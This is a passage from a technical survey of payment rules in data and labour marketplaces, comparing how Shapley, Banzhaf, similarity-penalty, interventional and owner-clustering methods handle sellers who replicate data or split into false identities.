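Suppose C has plenty of jobs, each worth 1, and the designer allows for m workers, counting A's original. If all m were present, k of them could complete k jobs with C. By Shapley's landlord formula, C would earn the average of the numbers from 0 to m, which is m/2, and each worker would earn 1/2. These are the weights. Now let A report its one original worker and no copies. The value is 1, and under the anonymity-proof Shapley value A receives

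(1/2) / (m/2 + 1/2) = 1/(m + 1).

If C has only one job, so that extra workers would be redundant, the same method gives A 1/(m² + 1).

| Workers the designer allows for | A's pay for one worker, plenty of jobs | A's pay for one worker, a single job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/101 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/10,001 |

In every row, A has one worker, C needs that worker, and together A and C complete one job. The payment falls towards zero only because the designer thinks more copies are possible.

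The rule also gives A an unusual incentive to make copies. With plenty of jobs and k workers reported, A receives k²/(m + k), compared with k/2 if the mechanism applied the ordinary Shapley value to the reported workers. With m at 100, A's first copy raises its pay by only about 0.03, although the copy completes a job worth 1. If each copy cost 0.1 to run, A would not start just one, but it could profit from starting 49, since 50 workers would bring in about 16.7. Pay per worker reaches 1/2 only when A has made every copy that the designer thought possible.

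Waiting for the reports and then listing only the reported skills in T does not solve the problem. The rule becomes the ordinary Shapley value again, and A can again earn 1/2 by hiding a redundant worker.

Some of the trouble comes from the proportional formula. When jobs are plentiful, the anonymity-proof core allows the designer to pay 1/2 for every worker, whatever m is. A then has no reason to hide workers, since it gets another 1/2 for each one it reports. But suppose C has a fixed number of jobs and the designer allows for at least one more worker than jobs. If all the possible workers were present, C could do without any one of them, and the core would give C everything. A single agent who owned all of them could hide all but one, so the designer must also pay nothing when only one worker is reported. When copying is free, there will nearly always be more possible workers than jobs.

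An upper bound is harmless when the mechanism only has to divide value among the reported skills. To protect against hiding, the mechanism must also account for skills an agent might not have reported. If A could be hiding any number of copies, the mechanism has to treat an honest A with one worker the same as an A that reports one worker and hides the rest.

The designer could reduce the problem by listing processors instead of programs. Processors are scarcer than copies, and two programs on one busy processor would count as a single resource. If A could run at most three workers at full speed, m would be 3, and with plenty of jobs A would receive 1/4 for reporting one. That is still half what it would receive if the designer knew it had no others.

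## The third view: paying nothing extra for redundant contributions

The rules of the second view were problematic because the designer had to guess how many copies an agent might be hiding. The third view keeps the reported names as players and needs no list of possible skills. It requires only replication robustness, which means that redundant replicas must never raise their owner's total.

The demand comes mainly from research on markets for training data, where copying is free. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a marketplace in which retailers sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors and a logistics company buys better forecasts of demand. The company can't know in advance which datasets will help, so it states what an improvement in accuracy is worth to it rather than bidding for particular datasets. The marketplace trains a model on the sellers'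 data, and the sellers divide what the company pays. A second copy of a dataset doesn't improve the forecast, so the company pays no more for it, and anything a seller gains by repeating its data comes out of other sellers' pay.

When C shared in the proceeds, a redundant second name lowered A's total from 1/2 to 1/3, but it raises A's total when C is a buyer outside the game. Suppose C pays 1 for a forecast, and two sellers, A and B, hold identical data that suffices for it. Each receives 1/2. If A lists its data a second time, the three interchangeable names receive 1/3 each, and A collects 2/3. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to argue that goods anyone can copy for free need a fairness condition beyond those that define the Shapley value.

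### Why the Shapley value rewards a replica

Han and colleagues explain the gain with two assumptions. The first is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. In symbols, if a coalition S lies inside a larger coalition T and player i is in neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

The second is that a replica adds as much value as the original would to a coalition that has neither, and adds no value to a coalition that already has the original or another replica.

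Let z(c) be i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of c other players. Under diminishing returns, z(c) never rises as c grows. With n players, i's Shapley value is the plain average of z(0), z(1) and so on up to z(n − 1), because i is equally likely to arrive in any position.

Suppose i now uses two names. In every order of arrival, the first name to arrive adds what i would have added at that point, and the second adds nothing. So i's total depends only on how many of the other players are present when the first name arrives. The earlier of two random arrivals tends to come sooner than a single one would, which puts more weight on small coalitions, where i adds most.

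In the paper's example, i adds 3 on its own, 2 to either of the players p and q, and 1 to both together. The Shapley value weights these three amounts equally and pays i 2. After one replication the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and i's total is

3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 = 7/3.

The Banzhaf value gives the three amounts weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the weighted sum is also 2. Replicating i once leaves the combined weights unchanged, because the Banzhaf value weights coalitions as if a separate coin toss decided whether each other name is in the coalition. Either of i's two names can add something only if the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each earns half of what i earned before and together they earn the same. With three names, each can add something only a quarter of the time, so together they earn 3/4 of the original pay. For m names the factor is m/2ᵐ⁻¹.

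Han and colleagues stop the example at one replica. Their formulas give the following totals if i adds more replicas. The last column shows the totals under a third rule, which they designed.

| Names i uses | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Robust Shapley total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

As i adds names, its Shapley total rises towards 3, the value i could produce alone, because one of its names almost always arrives before all the other players. Its Banzhaf total falls towards 0. Han and colleagues prove that the Shapley limit is v({i}) in every game that meets their two assumptions, and that each new replica brings a smaller gain than the one before.

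They also found an exact test for any rule that, like these, weights marginal contributions by coalition size alone. Such a rule is replication robust if and only if replication never increases the combined weight on coalitions up to any given size. The simplest rule that passes is leave-one-out, which pays each name what the group would lose without it. A single replica reduces its owner's pay to 0. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that two honest sellers with identical data would also receive nothing under leave-one-out, however useful the data is.

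The *Robust Shapley value* is a milder fix. It reduces the Shapley weights on small coalitions, so that a coalition with fewer than about half of the other players gets no more weight than a middle-sized one. In the example, this halves the weight on the 3 that i adds alone, and an honest i receives 1.5. If p and q contribute just as i does, the group produces 6 but the rule pays out only 4.5, even though nobody has replicated anything.

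The Banzhaf value is replication robust only in its raw form, before payments are scaled up to use all the revenue. In the market with two identical sellers, it pays A and B 1/2 each. If A lists its data twice, each of the three names receives 1/4. A still collects 1/2, but B's pay has halved, and a quarter of the revenue has no recipient. If the marketplace then scales up the payments, each name receives 1/3 and A is back at 2/3. Scaling undid the Banzhaf value's protection against splits in the same way, which is why Burnat and Davidson insist on labelling the two versions separately.

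Han and colleagues tested the theory on three classification tasks, one with map data about forests and two with photographs. Each test had three to five honest sellers and one who replicated. The average marginal contributions did fall as coalitions grew, and a replica added almost nothing once another was present. The replicator's share of the payments rose under the Shapley value and fell under the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it rests on a single comparison and training a neural network involves chance.

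These tests support the assumption that replicas are redundant, but it can't hold exactly for every learner. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) assume that duplicating a dataset doesn't change the model trained on it. That is true if training minimises the average error and every example appears twice. But a seller who duplicates only its own examples doubles their weight relative to the others. Burnat and Davidson point out that such copies can distort the final model even when the payment rule ignores them.

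A replicator can also alter its copies slightly to avoid detection. Han and colleagues model this by assuming that each altered replica is worth as much as the original to the other players, but adds at most a small amount ε to a coalition that already contains another replica. They prove that with k extra names, the alterations raise the owner's total by at most (k + 1)ε compared with exact replicas. So a rule that gives no reward for exact replicas gives at most a small reward for altered ones, as long as ε is small and the names are few.

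### A penalty for similar data

Instead of changing the weights on coalitions, Agarwal and colleagues compare the datasets themselves. Their rule first calculates each name's Shapley value φ and then reduces it according to how closely the name's data resembles everyone else's:

payment to m = φₘ × exp(−λ Σ s(m, j)).

The sum runs over all other names j. The similarity s(m, j) lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only if the two datasets are identical. Cosine similarity is one option. It treats each dataset as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows' directions match. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

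The proof of robustness sets λ to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so each additional identical dataset on the market halves a name's payment. If a seller uses m identical names instead of one, its total payment is multiplied by m/2ᵐ⁻¹, the same factor as under the Banzhaf value. The total can't rise, apart from a small error from estimating Shapley values on a random sample of orders. A smaller λ would not be enough, because Agarwal and colleagues show that c extra copies must always cut the payment per name to 1/(c + 1) of its former level or less, which means at least halving it for a single copy.

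The table applies the penalty, with λ at this value, to a case in which a buyer pays 1 for data that any one of the sellers could supply.

| Who lists the same data | Each name receives | A's total | Revenue left undistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, twice | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and an unrelated seller B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A twice, B once | 1/12 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| A and two unrelated sellers | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

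Two unrelated sellers with identical data receive 1/4 each, the same as the two names of a single replicator. Three names likewise receive the same payments whether they belong to two sellers or three. The paper's illustration sets λ to 1, which is harsher than the proof requires. With that setting, A receives about 0.18 alongside B, and its total falls to about 0.09 when it replicates.

With the penalty, the marketplace can no longer promise to distribute all the revenue. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable when the marketplace doesn't know who owns each name. If it distributes everything and treats identical data equally, each of three identical names must receive 1/3. That works for three separate sellers, but if A owns two of the names, it receives 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would get with one. The argument resembles the impossibility theorem of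 Yokoo and colleagues, with replicas in place of splits.

The workshop paper *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets* objects that the penalty lowers the pay of honest sellers who have replicated nothing. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) make the same objection in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, because the formula does not distinguish naturally correlated data from copied data. Honest sellers can lose most of their pay even when no two datasets are identical. Suppose ten retailers sell visitor counts, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5 because people tend to shop at the same hours. Each retailer's similarities to the others add up to 4.5, so the penalty multiplies its pay by about 0.044, and the ten together would receive less than 5% of the revenue.

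Agarwal and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it gives sellers a reason to offer information that nobody else has. That would be a good argument if sellers could choose what to collect, but in their model sellers can't improve their data and can only offer what they already have. About the only response open to a retailer with ordinary customers is to stay away. The similarity measure also doesn't depend on the buyer's task. Two datasets can be nearly identical overall but differ in exactly the details that make one of them useful.

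Other robust rules also reduce what honest sellers earn when their contributions overlap, though less directly. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a map of 20 possible sites for a facility such as a hospital and 50 customers who each use the open site that suits them best. Although no one has replicated a site, those with close neighbours rank lower under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value, while those far from the other candidates rank higher.

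Falconer and colleagues call a rule *weakly* replication robust if a replicator's total pay never rises, and *strictly* robust if it never changes. They add that weak robustness deters a seller who wants money, but not one who wants to hurt a competitor. In the table, A's second listing cuts A's pay by a third and B's by two thirds. Under the Banzhaf value, as the two-seller market showed, a first replica halves B's pay without reducing A's.

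Ohrimenko and colleagues avoid the penalty by charging for entry. Everyone who contributes data must also submit a prediction task and pay for the improvement that the shared model brings to it. A participant who enters a replica must enter it as a full participant, and so pays for it as well as earning from it. Suppose A and B each hold half of the data a model needs, and the model is useless with only one half but perfectly accurate with both. Each pays 1 for the improvement and receives 1 for its data, so both break even. If A enters under two names, there are three participants, and each entry is charged 1. By the paper's formula, A receives 5/8 for each name and B receives 7/4. A has paid 2 and received 5/4, so it loses 3/4.

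The method doesn't reduce an honest seller's pay just because its data resembles someone else's. But as Falconer and colleagues observe, it requires every seller to have its own prediction problem, which suits hospitals that pool their records better than it suits a firm that only sells data. The proof also assumes that each party's data becomes more useful as the others contribute more, the opposite of diminishing returns. Ohrimenko and colleagues say this condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

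### Paying for what the model uses

Falconer and colleagues trace the problem to how markets measure a coalition's value. In the markets they study, sellers supply features, which are columns of data such as a wind farm's recent output, to a buyer who wants a better forecast. Calculating Shapley payments requires estimating how good the forecast would be with only some of the features. The market trains one model on all of them and simulates a missing feature by filling in values from a probability distribution and averaging the results.

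The usual choice is an *observational* distribution, which fills in missing values with ones that are likely given the features present. Suppose the model relies on a feature X and ignores a replica of it. If X is missing but the replica is present, X can be filled in nearly correctly from the replica, and the forecast loses little accuracy. The replica therefore earns a share of the revenue even though the model doesn't use it.

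An *interventional* distribution removes this connection, because the market fills in values of X according to how often each occurs overall, regardless of the features that are present. A replica that the model doesn't use then has no effect on any coalition's forecast, so it earns nothing.

Falconer and colleagues define a replica as the original feature plus random noise unrelated to what the buyer wants to predict. Given enough data, a linear regression on the original and its noisy replicas puts all the weight on the original, which carries the same information without the noise. Adding replicas changes neither the original's weight nor anyone's pay, and the payments still add up to the full revenue, so the method is strictly robust.

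Suppose two sellers' features contribute equally, and one seller adds K replicas. Under the observational method, that seller's share rises from 1/2 to (1 + K)/(2 + K), which is 5/6 with four replicas. Under the interventional method, the share stays at 1/2.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a marketplace can't be robust and also pay out in full when it doesn't know who the sellers are. That proof concerns identical data, and here the noise makes the replica differ from the original. The proof of strict robustness fails for an exact copy, because the regression fits equally well however it divides the weight between two identical columns, so the copy's weight need not be zero.

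Two unrelated sellers do better than under the similarity penalty, as long as each one's data adds information the other's lacks. If two weather stations measure the same wind with independent errors, a regression predicts better by averaging their readings, so it gives weight to both and both earn money. But if one station's readings happen to equal the other's plus extra noise, that station earns nothing, as a replica would, even though its owner collected the readings honestly.

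Falconer and colleagues tested the method on simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, all within 150 kilometres of one another, for the years 2007 to 2013. One farm bought forecasts of its own output an hour ahead, and the others sold data on their output from the hour before. The sellers' data improved the forecasts by 10.6% on the data used to fit the model and by 13.3% on new data. Then one seller added four replicas of its data, which didn't improve accuracy. Under the observational method, its revenue rose above every other seller's, while four of the other sellers earned less. Under the interventional method, its revenue didn't change.

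The experiment also compared the earlier remedies. The similarity penalty left the same seller with much less than the other methods did, even before the seller replicated any data, because neighbouring wind farms naturally produce similar data. Under the Banzhaf value, the seller's revenue stayed the same after one replica and fell after more, as the theory predicts.

Before the test, the researchers removed two farms from the market because their data was redundant with the buyer's own, which made the test easier for the method. The results therefore show that the method resists a deliberate replicator, but they give little evidence of how it treats honest sellers whose data overlaps almost completely.

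The method is also weakest when contributions overlap strongly, as Falconer and colleagues acknowledge. If two farms a few kilometres apart always produce similar amounts, filling in one farm's output without regard to the other creates cases that never occur, such as full power at one and none at its neighbour. Nobody knows how the model behaves on such inputs. Strong correlation also makes the regression's weights, and therefore the payments, imprecise when there is little data, though this second problem fades as observations accumulate. Falconer and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as restricting the calculation to realistic combinations of values, but leave them to future work. A replicator can deliberately exploit this weakness by adding very little noise, which makes its replica almost perfectly correlated with the original.

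### Duplicates that add something

Another approach still pays for derived data that is useful. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of how a model was made to arrange contributions in stages, with raw data before the data derived from it. The contributions at each stage jointly receive what they add to everything before them, and a Shapley calculation divides that amount among them, so no revenue is left over. An exact duplicate that the records identify as derived adds nothing to its source and receives nothing, while the source keeps its pay. A derived dataset that teaches the model something new receives what it adds. Two sellers who collected the same raw data independently belong to the same stage, so each gets half of the payment for it.

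This approach treats copiers and unrelated sellers differently, which the similarity penalty can't do, but only because the marketplace has a record of which datasets are copies. A seller who lists a dataset under a second name is unlikely to declare it a copy, and without that record the copy counts as raw data.

The robustness theorems cover only duplicates that add nothing. Han and colleagues assume that a replica contributes 0 once another is present, Agarwal and colleagues assume that replicated features leave accuracy unchanged, and a replica in the wind-power market carries no information beyond the original. A's productive copy breaks this assumption, since C produces 1 with one of A's workers and 2 with both. The theorems therefore don't determine what A should receive for the second worker, under the Banzhaf value or any other rule. The bound for altered replicas doesn't help either,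 because for a copy that adds a whole job, ε is 1 and the bound is 2, which is everything the group produces.

A marketplace could still apply a robust rule to such a copy. A's two workers are identical, so if C resembles neither of them, the similarity penalty would halve the 1/2 that each of A's names earns under the Shapley value. A's total would be 1/2, the same as it earned with one worker, so it would receive nothing for completing the second job.

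## The fourth view: grouping names by owner or origin

The rules of the third view compare what names contribute and use no information about who controls them. The fourth view treats whoever controls the names as the player. A alone decides whether to appear under one name, two or fifty, so on this view the number of names should not affect A's share.

Bargaining gives another reason to think so. The Shapley value treats every name as a separate player who can join independently of the others, but A makes one decision about whether all its names take part.

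The distinction also matters in markets that set prices instead of dividing a total. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) separates identities from the *principal* who controls them. In its example, a principal owns one good and would also like a second. She replaces her identity with two, gives each a 50% chance of the good she owns, and has one ask for the first good and the other for the second. The procedure that computes prices then counts extra demand for the second good, although nobody's goods or wishes have changed. This can shift prices in her favour.

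The hard part is finding out who is behind a name. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that a distributed system can't stop people from creating multiple identities without a trusted authority or some scarce resource. Burnat and Davidson's mechanism relies instead on evidence that submissions belong together, and some of that evidence will be wrong.

### From submissions to clusters

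The mechanism works on units of submitted data, which can be single examples, documents or whole files. It has five steps.

1. It links two units if the evidence that they belong together passes a threshold θ. The evidence might be matching file hashes, similar content, licence records, watermarks, timestamps or a trusted record of origin.
2. It forms clusters from units that are connected by a chain of links. Two units can therefore share a cluster without resembling each other directly.
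3. It chooses a representative for each cluster. It can remove exact duplicates, keep a fixed number of units, or keep everything but hold the cluster's total weight in training constant.
4. It treats the clusters as players in a new game, the *quotient game*. A set of clusters is worth the performance of a model trained on their representatives, minus the performance of an untrained model. The mechanism then calculates the clusters' Shapley or Banzhaf values.
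5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts in the cluster.

Clustering alone only changes the list of players. The mechanism also needs the representatives, to stop repeated examples from distorting the model.

In the running game, suppose the mechanism has linked A1 and A2. If they are two presentations of one worker, that worker represents the cluster. The cluster and C then receive 1/2 each, so A's total stays at 1/2. If they hold two necessary skills, removing duplicates leaves both skills in place and A again receives 1/2, so in either case a second name no longer helps or hurts its owner.

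Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation gains its owner nothing under two conditions. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the rule for dividing a cluster's payment must give the owner the same total share of every cluster's payment no matter how many names the owner uses. Each cluster then earns what it earned before, and the owner collects the same share of it, so the owner's total stays the same.

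Real evidence rarely meets these conditions exactly, so the paper also bounds the gain in terms of four kinds of error. First, some of the attacker's variants may end up in clusters of their own and earn money there. Second, variants that stay in the right cluster can still change its representative, for instance by displacing honest examples when the mechanism keeps only a few. Third, the division inside a cluster may favour owners with more names. Finally, the mechanism has to estimate its payments from a sample of orders or coalitions, which adds noise.

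### DataMarket-Gym

To test the mechanism, Burnat and Davidson built DataMarket-Gym, a simulated market in which one provider attacks. The main experiment, with eight providers and 60 examples each, produced the splitting gains reported under the first view. The table shows the factor by which each attack multiplies the attacker's total pay, averaged over 50 random seeds.

| Attack | Every account a player | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by true owner |
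|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Spreads exact duplicates over extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Spreads near duplicates over extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Submits wrong labels under one account | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

All the columns use the Shapley value. The similarity test uses a strict cosine similarity threshold of 0.99. It works as well as knowing the true owner for duplicates, but does nothing against a split, because the attacker's three accounts have no examples in common. A trusted record of where each example came from also gives 1.61 for a split. Only information about the accounts themselves, such as shared payment details, behaviour or identity checks, could link them.

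The duplicate results changed little with the number of providers or the difficulty of the task. The gain from duplicates stayed between 1.69 and 1.81 under plain Shapley, and between 0.92 and 0.99 with clusters by true owner. Clustering also worked with the Banzhaf value, where the gain from duplicates was 0.87 and the gain from a split was 1.00.

The real-data experiments used photographs from CIFAR-10 and news articles from AG News, with four providers, 50 examples each and ten seeds. Existing neural networks turned each photograph or article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Under plain Shapley, near duplicates multiplied the attacker's payoff by 1.07 for images and 1.72 for text. Clustering by true owner reduced both factors to 1.00.

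Similarity could match that result only with the right threshold, and the thresholds that worked differed between the two datasets. For images, 0.90 or higher worked. For text, 0.90 or lower worked, while 0.95 missed the near duplicates and left a gain of 1.78. The researchers had made the near duplicates by adding random noise to the embeddings. The image embeddings are about 28 times as long as the text embeddings, so the same noise barely changed their direction. An image and its near duplicate therefore had a similarity of about 0.9998, compared with about 0.92 for text.

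If the threshold is also allowed to be too low, one provider's example counts as similar to a second provider's, another of the second provider's counts as similar to a third's, and soon every provider is in the same cluster. Burnat and Davidson simulate this chaining to predict a usable range of thresholds before any attack. They calibrated the prediction on IMDB film reviews, where thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 cut the gain from 1.90 to 1.01.

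They then tested it on STL-10, a new set of photographs, and thresholds of 0.80 and above gave a gain of 1.00, as predicted. But the attack gained nothing on STL-10 under plain Shapley either, so the test doesn't show that these thresholds prevent it. The test does show that a bad threshold can create a problem, since thresholds of 0.65 and below doubled the attacker's share.

The evidence is stronger for text than for images because the text experiments had a larger gain to remove. But adding noise to an embedding is a weak substitute for paraphrasing, since someone can keep rewriting a text until it no longer resembles the original. So the experiments don't measure how well the clusters would work against a seller who knows the threshold.

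### Shell companies

Even when ownership is fully known, firms can exploit grouping by owner if new owners are easy to create. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study mechanisms that treat each company's dataset as one player in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. In what they call a *shell company attack*, a firm can divide its data among subsidiaries, each counting as a separate player.

They prove that the attack raises the firm's expected pay when returns to data diminish at a slowing rate, as when successive examples add 8, 4 and 2 to performance. More exactly, if Ū(s) is the expected performance from s examples, the condition is

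Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0.

Learning curves often have this shape.

To fix this, they add a condition called *faithfulness*, which requires that a group's payment not depend on how everyone else is grouped. Only one rule satisfies this condition along with group versions of the Shapley value's conditions, and it pays each group the sum of the Shapley values of its individual examples.

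Suppose one group splits into single examples. Faithfulness keeps every other group's payment the same, and the payments must still add up to the full value, so the examples together receive what the group received. Their payments don't change if all the other groups then split too. At that point every example is a player and the payments are ordinary Shapley values, so the group's payment equals the sum of its examples' Shapley values.

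Lee and colleagues tried the faithful rule on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They asked it for logos by brand and calculated how to share royalties. When they split Google's images and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10, the usual group method gave each brand a larger total than before. For images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo, it even gave Google and Sprite each more than Vodafone. The faithful rule's shares stayed nearly the same.

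This rule treats each example as a player and gives a group the sum of its examples' shares, so despite the rule's name, grouping doesn't affect the shares. This is the second view applied to examples instead of skills, and it gives the same result in the split game. A receives 2/3 whether it uses one name or two, while clustering by owner gives A 1/2. Both rules prevent A from gaining by splitting, but they differ on how much A should receive even before the split.

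The faithful rule also takes the data as fixed, so it doesn't protect against duplicates. A seller can still earn more by listing its data twice, as it could under the ordinary Shapley value. Lee and colleagues leave the general problem open but suggest removing duplicates first where possible. Burnat and Davidson propose combining the two methods, using clusters to handle copied content and the faithful rule to handle shell companies.

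### Originals and copies as separate players

Sometimes the copier and the original seller are different people. Clustering by content puts them in the same cluster because their data has the same origin. If the mechanism divides the cluster's payment equally, the copier takes half of what the original seller would have earned.

In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, the same four researchers (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handle this case differently. They keep originals and derivatives as separate players but change the orders in which they can arrive. An original must always arrive before anything derived from it, as in the staged approach of Zheng and colleagues, but the record can link any two players instead of sorting everyone into stages. If a buyer pays 1 for B's data and K has copied it, B receives 1 and K receives 0.

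The method also gives each player a weight for factors such as trust, cost or legal risk. Within the required order, players with larger weights tend to arrive later, when others may already have supplied more of what these players bring.

In one test, the researchers gave eight providers 100 training images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One provider had original images and another had altered versions, such as rotated or blurred ones. Four more had images from generative models trained on those two sets. A copier took half its images from each of the first two providers, and a poisoner did the same but scrambled the labels. The researchers measured value as the accuracy of a simple classifier on 1,000 other images.

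The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. A two-stage rule, with original data first and everything else second, still gave the copier a positive value. When the rule used the full record of who had used whose images, the copier's value became negative. Larger weights for the altered, copied and poisoned data reduced those providers' values further.

A correct record of origins doesn't make the method replication robust, though. Suppose A and B have independently collected the same data, and A also lists a replica that it honestly declares as derived. Three orders are permitted: A's original, the replica, B; A's original, B, the replica; and B, A's original, the replica. If all three are equally likely, A's original comes first in two of them and earns 2/3. The replica earns nothing, but because it must come after the original, it makes the original more likely to come before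 B. Giving the replica a very large weight puts it after B as well and returns A's share to 1/2.

Somebody has to supply the record of origins, and mistakes in it can change the values. Lee and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income from 12 personal characteristics, some of which must come before others. Most changes to a single link in the required order shifted the values by less than 5%, but a few links mattered much more. They think the method should be sensitive to such changes. When two people claim the same discovery, which of them came first, or whether they worked independently, ought to make a large difference.

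The evidence about who came first may be uncertain. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives unlikely orders less weight instead of ruling them out. If the evidence makes B four times as likely to arrive before K as after K, B receives 0.8 and K receives 0.2.

The evaluator decides how strongly to weigh such evidence, and this choice can change the result a great deal. One test divided credit among 20 language models for answers that combined their responses. GPT-4's value was 1.26 without priorities and 6.85 when the method strongly favoured early arrival for models that people had preferred in direct comparisons.

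### Removing the copy or keeping its work

A productive copy raises a problem that duplicate data doesn't. If A's two workers run the same program, the mechanism will cluster them by similarity and remove one as a duplicate. It then calculates payments as if C and A could complete only one job, although they complete two. A receives 1/2, the same as without the copy.

The group has produced 2, but the mechanism has distributed only 1. Scaling up the payments would give A and C 1 each, but that works only because nobody else is involved. Suppose an unrelated worker B completes a third job. If all three jobs were counted, A would earn 1 for its two jobs and B would earn 1/2 for its one. After removing A's copy and scaling up the payments, A and B would receive 3/4 each, so B would collect part of the pay for A's second job.

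Grouping doesn't require discarding anything. The *Owen value*, an older idea in game theory, starts from a given division of the players into groups, called unions. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines the quotient game, which is played between unions, so that a set of unions is worth whatever all their members can produce together. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains that the value is then divided in two steps. Each union receives its Shapley value in the quotient game, and its members divide that amount by a second Shapley calculation.

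If A's names form one group, A's total is half of what C and all of A's workers produce together. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming the mechanism has correctly linked A's names.

| What A does | A's total if every name is a player | A's total if the mechanism removes duplicates | A's total if the group keeps all its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one name | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
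| Splits two necessary skills | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adds a redundant second name | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adds a productive copy | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column is the only one in which shares depend on work but not on names. In that column, a copy that completed half a job would raise A's total from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas a mechanism that removed the copy as a duplicate would give A nothing for that work. Grouping by owner also removes A's reason to hide a spare worker when C has a single job, because A's group receives 1/2 whether it reports one worker or both.

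Removing exact duplicates is usually right for training data, but applying the same test to workers would be a mistake, because two identical programs can do twice as much work as one.

The drawback of grouping by owner is that payments depend on what counts as one owner. When C has one job, two independent workers earn 1/3 between them, but they earn 1/2 if they merge into one firm. If A moves one of its two necessary skills into a separate company run by a friend, A and that company together collect 2/3. Knudsen and Østerdal's theorem implies that a rule based only on what the owners can produce can't remove both the incentive to merge and the incentive to split. The fourth view therefore makes false names worthless but rewards real or apparent changes of ownership. It still helps if setting up a company costs more than opening an account.

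### Strangers in one cluster

Similarity is an unreliable sign of common origin, as Bara's analysts illustrated, so a mechanism that relies on it will sometimes merge unrelated people.

When the mechanism wrongly groups two unrelated workers under one owner, the effect on them depends on how their work combines. Suppose both workers deal with C and the mechanism divides the group's payment equally between them.

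| The two workers | Each earns as a separate player | Each earns if merged, with all work kept | Each earns if merged, with duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have different skills, both necessary for the one job | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Can each do C's only job | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Can each do one of C's two jobs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The mistake costs workers with complementary skills a quarter of their pay, while two workers who compete for one job gain at C's expense. Two workers who each have their own job lose nothing if the mechanism keeps all their work, but lose half their pay if it treats one of them as a duplicate. So a mechanism that is unsure who owns what does less damage by grouping names than by deleting contributions. Keeping only one unit from each cluster could be even worse, because the workers with complementary skills would then appear to produce nothing.

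False merges can also help an attacker. Burnat and Davidson started with correct clusters and added errors at random, using the near-duplicate attack and 30 seeds. Cutting 40% of the true links raised the attacker's gain only from 0.96 to 1.13. Wrongly linking different providers at a rate of 40% raised it to 2.46, above the 1.71 the attack achieved with no clustering. The error in the providers' payments rose from 0.015 to 0.32.

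Much of this damage comes from dividing each cluster's payment equally among accounts. If a cluster contains one of A's names and g accounts belonging to other people, A receives 1/(g + 1) of its payment. With h names, A receives h/(g + h). Once all eight providers are in one cluster, the mechanism pays every account the same amount, and splitting is as profitable as it would be without the Shapley calculation.

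Dividing by the number of distinct examples each account supplied works better. With a false-merge rate of 20%, the gain from near duplicates fell from 1.80 to 1.38. The gain from splitting into three accounts fell from 1.82 to 0.84, so the attacker lost money. But the method requires knowing who should get credit for an example that several accounts submitted, which was easy in the experiment because each account clearly belonged to one provider. It also doesn't restore the pay of honest providers who were wrongly clustered together.

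Attackers can also exploit clustering when a market uses it to reject suspicious contributions. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) examines markets where sellers train a shared model on private data and sell the resulting updates. In one attack, false sellers submit many updates that closely resemble one another. This dense cluster pulls the average towards itself, and the filter starts to reject honest updates that are now far from it. The false sellers can also make their updates more uniform than honest ones, which naturally vary. Honest sellers with unusual data are the most likely to be excluded, even though their data may be what would improve the model most.

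## How the false-name results change when a copy does real work

Most of the theorems so far compare two reports of the same resources, or assume that a replica adds nothing once the original is present. They don't cover a working copy, which adds something new and often has its own name, both of which change its owner's payoff.

To separate them, let the copy add an amount q. C still produces 1 with either of A's workers, and produces 1 + q with both. The copy is redundant if q is 0 and completes a whole second job if q is 1. If q is between 0 and 1, the copy might complete a less valuable job, or work at part speed because it shares a processor with the original.

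### The capacity effect and the name effect

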